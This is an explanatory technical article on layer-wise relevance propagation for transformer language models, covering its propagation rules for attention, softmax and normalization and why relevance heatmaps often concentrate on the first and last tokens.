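# Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers and its bias towards the first and last tokens

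## How relevance propagation scores the words of an input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output by passing the output score backwards, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. A token's share of the score is its relevance.

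To see which words of a prompt drove an answer, a user can run LRP and colour each token by its relevance. The first token, the last token or both often score far higher than every content word, so the words the user was looking for are almost white.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) released the software library LXT alongside *AttnLRP*, their version of LRP for transformers (the type of network behind current language models). *Latent Feature Attribution*, a page of LXT's documentation, traces relevance through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt mentions 5 cats and 3 dogs and ends "My cats love to play with my", and the model continues with "dogs". The final "my" has the highest relevance. In the early layers, the start token, a special token that many models place before every input, stands out together with "cats" and "dogs". The start token's relevance turns negative in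 later layers.

It is hard to say how common this is, because the evidence is scattered. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, LXT's developers list the models their library supports. They mark Alibaba's Qwen 3 with the warning "Attribution skewed toward first token", but attach no such warning to Llama, Gemma 3 or Qwen 2. Yet Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, met the problem with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They studied how worked examples in a prompt influenced the model's answer to one optimization problem, and left the first token out of their heatmaps because its score can hide the other tokens. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, dropped all special tokens and chat-template tokens before comparing the parts of their prompts.

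The closest thing to a measurement of relevance by position comes from older work on translation. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) averaged relevance over 1,000 sentence pairs in an English–French model. The end-of-sentence token of the source contributed much more than any other position, followed by the final punctuation mark and the last content word. This is a solid result for one small translation model, but it doesn't show that Llama or Qwen follow the same pattern.

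Plotting conventions make the problem look worse. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* divides every score by the largest absolute score before drawing the heatmap. If the start token scores 40 and "cats" scores 2, "cats" appears at a twentieth of full colour intensity, however much it matters compared with the other content words.

### The parts of a transformer that relevance passes through

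A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and keeps one running vector at every position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes updates from it and adds them back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ performs

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

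where the first update comes from attention and the second from a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information from one position to another.

It does so in several parallel units called heads. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others by taking dot products, and a function called softmax turns the results into attention weights. Softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. The head's output at that position is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key,

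$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

Queries and keys, in other words, settle where a position looks, and values are what it gets from there.

Most chat models are decoder-only, the design that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as standard for GPT, Gemini and Claude. These models apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. As a result, every position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, while the last token can attend to every position but no other position can attend to it.

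Before attention and before the feed-forward network, a normalization layer rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and many newer models use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. In both cases the divisor depends on all the components, which complicates the relevance calculation.

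After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix and gets one number for each token in its vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{logit}_w = x_T^L \cdot U_w,$$

with $x_T^L$ the final vector at the last position $T$ and $U_w$ the column of the output matrix that belongs to token $w$. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities, but LRP usually explains the logit itself. All the relevance in a decoder-only model thus starts out at the last position and has to travel through attention to get anywhere else.

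Encoder models such as Google's BERT differ on these points. They have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. BERT puts a classification token (CLS) at the front of each input and a separator token (SEP) at the end. When someone trains BERT to classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative, the classifier normally takes its input from the CLS position, so relevance starts at the first token instead of the last. Findings about "the first token" in BERT and in Llama therefore concern different things.

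### Conservation and the basic rules

Bach and colleagues define LRP through constraints, and many formulas can satisfy them. The main constraint is conservation: relevance sums to the same total in every layer, and that total is the output being explained,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Positive relevance stands for evidence in favour of the output and negative relevance for evidence against it.

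Bach and colleagues give a counterexample to show that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. In a linear model whose two inputs contribute +5 and −4, the output is 1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs scores of 5/9 and 4/9, which sum to 1 as conservation requires. But both scores are positive, even though the second input lowered the output.

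The rule that they propose for neural networks follows the forward computation instead. A neuron $j$ adds up its inputs $x_i$ times their weights $w_{ij}$, plus a constant called the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

On the way back, each input gets the fraction of the neuron's relevance $R_j$ that it contributed to the sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

An input usually feeds many neurons, and its relevance is the total of what comes back from all of them.

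Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1.5 and 1, and no bias. The inputs contribute 3 and 1, which sum to 4. If the neuron receives relevance of 8, the first input gets three quarters of it, 6, and the second gets 2. Adding a bias of 1 raises the sum to 5. If the neuron then receives relevance of 10, the inputs get 6 and 2, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. In general, a bias $b_j$ absorbs the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance, where $z_j$ is the sum including the bias. If the bias and the sum have opposite signs, the inputs get more relevance in total than the neuron received. With a bias of −2, for example, the sum is 2, and relevance of 10 gives the inputs 15 and 5, twice the amount received.

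Achtibat and colleagues count the bias as an additional input whose value is always one, so that the relevance it absorbs is not lost. They also mention two stricter alternatives, spreading the bias's share equally over the real inputs or leaving the bias out of the calculation. Because biases absorb relevance, the token scores need not add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues note that they do so exactly only if all of the model's biases are set to zero, which is a handy way to test whether an implementation is correct. BERT and GPT-2 have biases throughout, while Llama's linear layers have none.

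Scores can be larger in magnitude than the relevance they divide, as in the case of +5 and −4. These contributions sum to 1, so the proportional rule gives the first input 500% of the neuron's relevance and the second −400%. If the neuron receives relevance of 1, the scores are +5 and −4; if it receives 10, they are +50 and −40. Conservation holds in both cases because it restricts only the total.

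This is not necessarily a mistake. If the neuron is the model's output, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to −4, a change of 5, which matches the score. The problem arises deeper in a network, where the relevance that arrives at a neuron may be unrelated to the size of its sum. If the contributions are 5 and −4.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into +500 and −499. Messages from other neurons may or may not cancel these numbers. Bach and colleagues describe it as a drawback of the rule that relevance "can take unbounded values" when the sum is small.

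Their remedy is a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, which gives the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The constant absorbs some relevance, much as a bias does. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the inputs that scored +5 and −4 would score +4 and −3.2, and the constant would absorb a fifth of the total. For transformers, however, Achtibat and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ far smaller than the sum, so that it prevents division by zero but absorbs a negligible amount of relevance, leaving the scores very close to +5 and −4. The epsilon rule can therefore be expected to produce large scores of opposite sign at any position in the input.

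Bach and colleagues offer a second rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, with a weight for each. Voita and colleagues put all the weight on the positive contributions, which in the example would give all the relevance to the first input and none to the second. The resulting scores are never negative and can be read as proportions of the total, but they don't show evidence against the output. Voita and colleagues accepted this loss after looking at heatmaps that included negative contributions and finding no reasonable patterns in them.

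A feed-forward network applies an element-wise function between its linear steps. Each output of this function depends on a single input, so the identity rule passes all of the output's relevance to that input, whatever the function's shape. The epsilon rule, with weights of one, also covers the addition of a layer's update to the residual stream. If a component of the stream was 3 and the update adds 1, three quarters of the relevance continues along the stream and one quarter goes into the layer.

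At the input layer, each component of a token's vector has its own relevance, and the token's score is the sum of these relevances. A score near zero can therefore mean that all the components had little relevance, or that large positive and negative relevances cancelled out.

These rules do not cover a whole transformer. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values, and normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Current versions of LRP differ in how they handle attention. The fixed-attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also propagates relevance through them.

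### Three questions that a heatmap might answer

People who ask which words "mattered" can mean several things, and an honest answer to one of them may be useless for another.

LRP most directly addresses the question of what the model computed with, since it divides up the numbers that occurred in one particular run. Gradient-based methods instead measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates the difference with a linear model. Sensitivity analysis, a gradient method, scores an input by its weight alone, either squared or as an absolute value, while relevance also depends on the input's actual value. An input with a weight of 10 and a value of 0 gets a squared sensitivity of 100 because changing it would change the output, but it gets a relevance of 0 because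 it added nothing to the output in this run.

Or they may want to know what would have changed without a given word. The leave-one-out score puts a number on that. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define it as

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

the output for the full input minus the output with part $i$ removed. It takes one extra run of the model for every token, and this cost is much of the reason why anyone wants a shortcut such as LRP. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the same reason for training a cheaper substitute.

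For a linear neuron without bias, relevance and the leave-one-out score agree, as the drop from 1 to −4 showed. They can differ when inputs interact. An example from You et al. is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. Setting any factor to zero makes the output zero, so each factor has a leave-one-out score of 24, and these scores sum to 72. Relevance has to sum to 24, so it cannot match all three. Repetition lowers leave-one-out scores instead. If a review calls a film "awful" twice and once would have been enough, deleting either "awful" changes the output little, though the model may have used both.

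Running the model "without" a token can mean deleting it, which moves all later tokens up by one position, or putting a neutral token in its place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a third approach, in which the prompt keeps its length and the token at that position could be anything in the vocabulary. The choice may not matter much for an ordinary word, but a start token was at the front of the model's inputs throughout training, so deleting it creates a kind of input that almost none of the training covered.

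Most users, though, want to know which words carry the meaning that mattered. The answer depends on the language as much as on the model, and it can be checked only in special cases. Arras and colleagues use one such case. In English, the subject of a sentence determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so an explanation of the model's choice between "is" and "are" should point to the subject.

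In the prompt about the pets, a person asking this last question would probably point to "dogs" and "cats". The final "my" could reasonably count as important under the other two questions, because the model assembles its prediction at that position and because removing the word would change what should come next. The start token has no meaning, so it is useless as a keyword, but its relevance could still accurately record what the model computed with.

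## Propagation rules that hold the attention weights fixed

The epsilon rule assumes that the weight on each input is the same for every prompt, but attention weights depend on the prompt, as the values do. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and relevance of 1 arrives at their product. If the weight is held fixed, the value accounts for the whole product and gets relevance of 1. The weight likewise gets 1 if the value is held fixed, so applying the rule to both gives a total relevance of 2. Achtibat and colleagues prove that relevance also doubles in the full matrix product of attention weights and values.

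Softmax and normalization also complicate relevance propagation. If all $n$ inputs of a softmax are zero, each output is still $1/n$, which cannot be attributed to any input. Normalization divides all components by the same value, so its output is not a sum of separate contributions either.

### Early versions for attention

Achtibat and colleagues credit Ding, Liu, Luan and Sun, who studied machine translation in 2017, with the first use of LRP on attention layers. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, adopted those rules to rank the attention heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. For an element-wise product, the rules give each factor a share of the relevance in proportion to its size, so an attention weight of 0.5 gets about 11% and a value of 4 gets about 89%. This conserves relevance, but the split is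 somewhat arbitrary. Making the values ten times larger and shrinking the next weight matrix to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged, yet the attention weight's share would fall from 11% to about 1%.

The 2019 study stopped the backward pass at the encoder layer of interest and added up the relevance of each head, so it did not score the tokens. The resulting ranking of heads held up fairly well. LRP singled out a few heads in each layer, many of which had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word. A separate pruning method removed the heads with such functions last. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points.

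To compare source and target contributions, Voita and colleagues later had to carry relevance all the way to the tokens. They handled softmax and LayerNorm with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function with slopes and a constant. The constant belongs to no particular input, so they shared it equally among all $n$ of them:

$$z_i = \frac{f(0)}{n} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,x_i .$$

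Achtibat and colleagues object that equal sharing gives relevance to an input of zero. In attention, that input is a dot product whose terms cancel, so the epsilon rule, applied one step further back, divides by a sum near zero. When they tried equal sharing on a question about Mount Everest, scores reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$, while scores under the fixed-attention rule stayed between −4 and 4.

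However, their derivation assumes the epsilon rule. Voita and colleagues kept only positive contributions, whose shares cannot exceed 100%, so the translation results may not have been affected by this explosion. Achtibat and colleagues still left the positive-only version out of their main comparison because preliminary runs were numerically unstable.

Relevance scores can become very large at skip connections, where a layer's update is added to the residual stream, even though the addition conserves total relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives an example in which one component of the stream is $e^a$ and the update is $1 - e^a$. For $a = 10$, these are about 22,026 and −22,025. They sum to 1, so a relevance of 1 is split into two scores with these same values.

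Their remedy rescales the two branches so that each branch's total is proportional to its absolute size. For a single component with contributions of +5 and −4, this gives 5/9 and 4/9. Bach and colleagues had used the same split to show that conservation does not guarantee a sensible explanation. The scores stay bounded, but a branch that contributed negatively to the output can receive a positive score.

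Unlike ordinary LRP, the method of Chefer and colleagues then multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive part, and combines the result across layers. In a test on ImageNet photographs that masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 for their method and 41.9 for an earlier form of LRP (lower is better). The final heatmap leaves out CLS and the separators, so it doesn't show how much relevance collected on those tokens.

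### Where gradient times input breaks conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out which parts of a transformer break conservation and replaced the rules for those parts only. They started from gradient × input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear layer without bias, gradient × input gives the same scores as LRP's proportional rule. It therefore amounts to a version of LRP with a default rule for every layer, and one can check whether each layer conserves relevance.

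An attention head fails the check. Let $p_{ij}$ be the attention weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$, and $q_{ij}$ the score from which softmax computes that weight. Ali and colleagues treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, so the head's output is $y_j = \sum_i x_i p_{ij}$. With $x'_j$ for the vectors that supply the queries, they derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \operatorname{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

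The last term is the error. It contains the attention-weighted covariance between how well a token matches the query and what the token contains. In a trained model, this covariance will rarely be zero, since the match is computed from the token's content.

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the component being explained is 3 in the first token and 1 in the second. The head's output is 2.76, and the covariance between the scores and the components, under these weights, is 0.42. Gradient × input adds this covariance twice, so it assigns a total relevance of 3.60, about 30% too much. If the two components were swapped, the covariance would be negative and the total relevance would be too low. The explanation therefore gives some heads too much relevance and others too little.

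LayerNorm does far more damage. The result that Ali and colleagues derive for it simplifies to

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. (Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99%, but the same values give 99.9999%.)

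This happens because normalization cancels changes of scale. If every component grows by 10%, the standard deviation also grows by 10%, and the output stays the same. The gradient × input scores add up to the effect of scaling all the inputs together, so their sum here is close to zero.

RMSNorm behaves the same way and is easier to calculate. The root mean square of the vector (3, 4) is 3.54, so its first output is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Raising the first component raises this output, while raising the second lowers it by increasing the divisor. Slope times input is +0.54 for the first component and −0.54 for the second. These cancel, so the constant term of the linearization, which acts as a bias, absorbs the entire 0.85.

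### Treating the weights and the divisor as constants

The solution that Ali and colleagues propose is to treat the troublesome quantities as constants while computing the explanation. If the attention weights are constants, a head is an ordinary linear layer and the proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j).$$

In the two-token example, the contributions are 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 and 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, which add up to the output of 2.76.

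For LayerNorm the constant is the divisor. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear, and the divisor cancels out of the proportional rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of components and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. RMSNorm subtracts no mean, so each component keeps its relevance. In the vector (3, 4), the 3 gets all of the first output's 0.85.

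Achtibat and colleagues adopt this treatment of normalization and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the actual input. The derivation either assigns the constant left over from the expansion to the component it came from or drops it, so it is more a rationale for the rule than independent support for it.

Running gradient × input with the attention weights and the divisors "detached" gives the same scores as these formulas, so nobody needs to program the formulas themselves. Deep-learning software treats a detached quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. Arras and colleagues prove that the scores are the same and note that this calculation needs no stabilizing constant, because it never divides by a neuron's sum. On a data set of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient × input and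 0.024 for the prediction itself.

Arras and colleagues identify the rule for attention with the older "signal-take-all" rule for recurrent networks. These networks multiply a signal by a gate that controls how much of the signal passes. The signal-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In attention, the value is the signal and the attention weight is the gate.

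### What the experiments support

Ali and colleagues tested the two rules on nine data sets. Seven were for text classification, including film reviews from IMDB (50,000) and SST-2 (11,844) and tweets labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The other two, of handwritten digits and molecules, required a graph transformer. The text models used BERT's tokenizer and started from its embeddings.

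In the activation test, the researchers replaced every token with a placeholder and restored the originals in order of relevance, highest first. If the explanation is good, the probability of the correct class rises early, which gives a larger area under the curve. In the pruning test, they replaced tokens starting with those whose relevance was closest to zero and measured the squared change in the model's output, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

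The baselines included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, and generic attention explainability (GAE), which combines attention weights with gradients.

| Method | IMDB, activation (higher is better) | SST-2, activation (higher is better) | IMDB, pruning (lower is better) | SST-2, pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
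| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm divisor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Combining the LayerNorm rule with fixed attention weights gave the best results on all nine data sets in both tests. In the activation test, most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule, which on its own raised the score of gradient × input by between 0.005 and 0.083. Also fixing the attention weights added between 0.001 and 0.015, and on IMDB, fixing them without the LayerNorm rule made the result slightly worse. The pruning results are more favorable to fixed attention, which lowered the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. The experiments are strong evidence for the LayerNorm rule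 and much weaker evidence for fixed attention.

Both tests also provide little evidence about bias towards the first and last tokens. They use only the ranking of tokens by score, so a token with a hugely inflated score harms the result no more than one that narrowly ranks first. The models tested were also classifiers that chose among a few labels rather than predicting the next word.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation by comparing the sum of the scores with the model's output. With both rules, the sum closely matched the output on SST-2 and the digits. With gradient × input, the two were almost anticorrelated on the digits. The researchers attributed the small remaining errors to biases. The feed-forward network may also contribute, because this early implementation had no LRP rule for the activation function, as Arras and colleagues note. *Revisiting LRP* argues that the existing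 rules still violate conservation because they ignore the encoding of each token's position.

Ali and colleagues also used such scores to examine how a public sentiment classifier treats people's names. Across SST-2, they collected each name's relevance to the difference between the positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "lee" and "barry" contributed most towards a positive classification, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" towards a negative one.

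### What the rule leaves out

The best argument for holding the attention weights fixed is that a head's output can then be divided among the tokens without approximation, because it is a weighted average of values once the weights are given. The scores describe what content the head moved and from where, but not why the head attended to those tokens. The rule also takes little compute and is numerically stable. Even Achtibat and colleagues, whose AttnLRP drops the restriction, recommend it for image models when speed matters. These advantages don't show whether the scores match leave-one-out scores, a comparison that You and colleagues make separately.

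The fixed-attention rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys, even though the attention scores they set can have a large effect on the output. In the example with two tokens, swapping those scores would lower the head's output from 2.76 to 1.24 without changing what the tokens contain.

Some words in real prompts can affect the output mainly by directing attention. Suppose a prompt mentions "dogs" and later ends with "My cats love to play with my", and a head at the final "my" attends to animals other than cats. "Cats" helps to form the query, which leads the head to attend to "dogs" and copy it. The rule assigns relevance to "dogs" for the copied content, but "cats" gets none from this head for its part in the query, though it may still receive relevance through the values of other heads. This is a serious omission for a user who wants to know which words drove the answer. It also rules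 out using LRP to study the query and key parts of the network.

Rules that hold the attention weights fixed can also assign high relevance to the start token. In the Mount Everest example from Achtibat and colleagues, the model had to find how high the 1922 expedition climbed. The fixed-attention heatmap focused strongly on the start token and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "Context" and "attracts". Arras and colleagues saw something similar with ALTI-Logit, a different attribution method that also treats attention weights and normalization divisors as constants. In their sample heatmaps for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, it gave high importance to both the start token and the subject of the sentence. The evidence is one heatmap from the first paper and five from the second, all chosen as illustrations, so it shows that the problem can occur under fixed attention but not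 how often.

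## Propagation rules that pass through the attention weights

To give "cats" credit for steering a head towards "dogs", relevance has to go from the head's output into the attention weights, back through softmax and on to the queries and keys. AttnLRP has a rule for each of these steps. Achtibat and colleagues derive them all from a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j .$$

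Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and the constant $\tilde b_j$ holds everything that the slopes leave over, including the error of the approximation. An input's relevance is its slope times its value, scaled by the relevance that arrives:

$$R_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x) + \varepsilon}.$$

For a linear layer, this is the epsilon rule. For other functions, the constant can receive a large share of the relevance, which AttnLRP handles differently in products and in softmax.

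### An equal split between weights and values

Suppose again that an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4. The slope with respect to the weight is 4, so slope times input is 2. For the value it is also 2. These add up to 4 although the product is only 2, so the constant must be −2. AttnLRP divides the constant equally between the factors, which leaves each of them with 1, or half of the product. With $N$ factors, each gets the same fraction:

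$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\,R_j .$$

Leaving the constant out and rescaling gives the same result. The equal split stops relevance from doubling. It also avoids a weakness of the oldest rule for attention, which split relevance by size, so that making the values ten times larger changed the split.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings, give the same split. Each member gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the team could assemble. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added. Each of the two factors is last in half of the orders, so each gets half of the product.

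That argument depends on using zero as the baseline for an absent attention weight. If the baseline were 0.1 instead, which is what each of ten tokens would get from a head that attends uniformly, the value would receive 1.2 and the attention weight 0.8. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so zero isn't obviously the better baseline.

In a real head, component $p$ of the output at position $j$ is a sum of such products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum with the epsilon rule and then halves each term:

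$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

The two-token head from the previous section had attention scores of 2 and 0, weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and values of 3 and 1, so its output was 2.76. If the output receives relevance of 2.76, the two products of weight and value receive 2.64 and 0.12. The values get half of that, 1.32 and 0.06, and the weights get the other half. If the attention weights were held fixed, the values would receive all 2.76.

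### What softmax absorbs

The relevance of the weights now has to pass through softmax to the attention scores. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $s_i$ its weight, the slopes of softmax are

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} s_i(1-s_i) & \text{for } i=j,\\ -s_i s_j & \text{for } i\neq j. \end{cases}$$

Multiplying each slope by $x_i$ and by $R_j/s_j$ gives the relevance that weight $j$ sends to score $i$. This is $x_i(1-s_i)R_i$ from the token's own weight and $-x_i s_i R_j$ from every other weight. The sum is AttnLRP's softmax rule:

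$$R(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the relevance that a token's weight received minus what it would have received if relevance were divided in proportion to attention. In the example, the first token has 88% of the attention, but its weight received 1.32 of the 1.38, or 96%. That is 0.105 more than its proportional share, and multiplying this excess by the token's score of 2 gives 0.21. The second token's score is zero, so it gets nothing. Of the 2.76 that arrived at the head, 1.38 goes to the values and 0.21 to the scores, and the constant absorbs the remaining 1.17.

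The 0.21 is half of the 0.42 covariance that gradient × input counted twice in the same head. AttnLRP therefore keeps a reduced version of the term that Ali and colleagues treated as an error and removed.

Ali and colleagues want strict conservation, so they argue that the linear version of a non-linear function should normally have no constant term. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for functions that return zero when all their inputs are zero, such as products and RMSNorm. Softmax returns $1/N$ for $N$ scores of zero, which they compare to the bias of a linear layer.

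They also had practical reasons. Dividing the constant equally among the scores had caused the explosion in the Mount Everest example, and passing each weight's relevance straight to its own score had the same effect.

Leaving out the constant can reverse signs. In the example, a higher score for the first token lowers the second token's weight, so the slope term is negative (−0.21). It is also the only nonzero slope term for that weight. Without the constant, the rule would divide this term by itself, and the first token's score would get all of the second weight's relevance with a positive sign.

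The comparison with a bias is only partly convincing. If both scores were zero, each weight would be 0.5, but the constants in the example are 0.67 and 0.33 because they also contain the approximation error. Some of the relevance that softmax absorbs might therefore belong to the scores.

The way the rule divides relevance among the tokens also changes when the same constant is added to every score, even though this doesn't affect the attention weights or the model's output. For example, scores of 1 and −1 produce the same weights as 2 and 0. With 2 and 0, the rule assigns 0.21 to the first token's score and nothing to the second's, but with 1 and −1 it would assign 0.105 to each, for the same total.

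If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the slopes of softmax shrink towards zero and the constant term absorbs the relevance that reached the attention weights. The other half of the head's relevance still flows through the values, so the explanation continues to earlier layers. The model's final softmax has no second path like this, which is one reason to explain the logit instead of the probability.

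### From the scores to queries and keys

The attention scores, $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, are also a matrix product, so the rule for matrix products applies again. It splits the 0.21 in the example equally, with 0.105 going to the query and 0.105 to the first token's key. The key's half goes to the attended token, and the query's half stays at the attending position. Both then pass through linear layers into the residual stream.

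In the prompt about the pets, the query's half of the relevance therefore goes to the final "my". It reaches "cats" only if attention in earlier layers moved information from "cats" to that position. The fixed-attention rule would have given the query no relevance.

AttnLRP applies the same rules outside attention. The feed-forward networks in Llama models multiply two vectors, one of which acts as a gate on the other, and AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a softmax to choose among several feed-forward networks, so the softmax rule applies there too. Ali and colleagues had covered neither case. For their comparison, Achtibat and colleagues extended the older method in line with its existing rules, treating the gates as constants.

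### The original tests and the start token

The 2024 experiments with LLaMa 2-7b used 4,000 samples for each of two tasks, classifying film reviews from IMDB and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. The researchers ranked the tokens of each input by relevance and replaced their embeddings with zeros one at a time, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant. After each step they recorded the logit being explained. If the ranking is good, the logit falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are.

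The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, which equals the gap between the logits averaged over all steps. A score of 2.50 means that the logit was on average 2.50 higher when the least relevant tokens were perturbed first than when the most relevant were.

For two other models, the researchers used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these questions for which the token with the highest relevance lies inside the correct answer in the passage. This measure assumes that the model relied on the answer and not on the words around it, an assumption the researchers concede is not entirely accurate.

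| Method | IMDB, area | Wikipedia, area | Mixtral 8x7b, top-1 | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fixed-attention rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

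(Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.)

AttnLRP had the highest score in every column, although GAE tied with it on Flan-T5 and came close on Wikipedia. A second SQuAD measure was the overlap between the answer and all tokens with positive relevance. On that measure, AtMan did better than AttnLRP on Mixtral, with 0.83 against 0.72.

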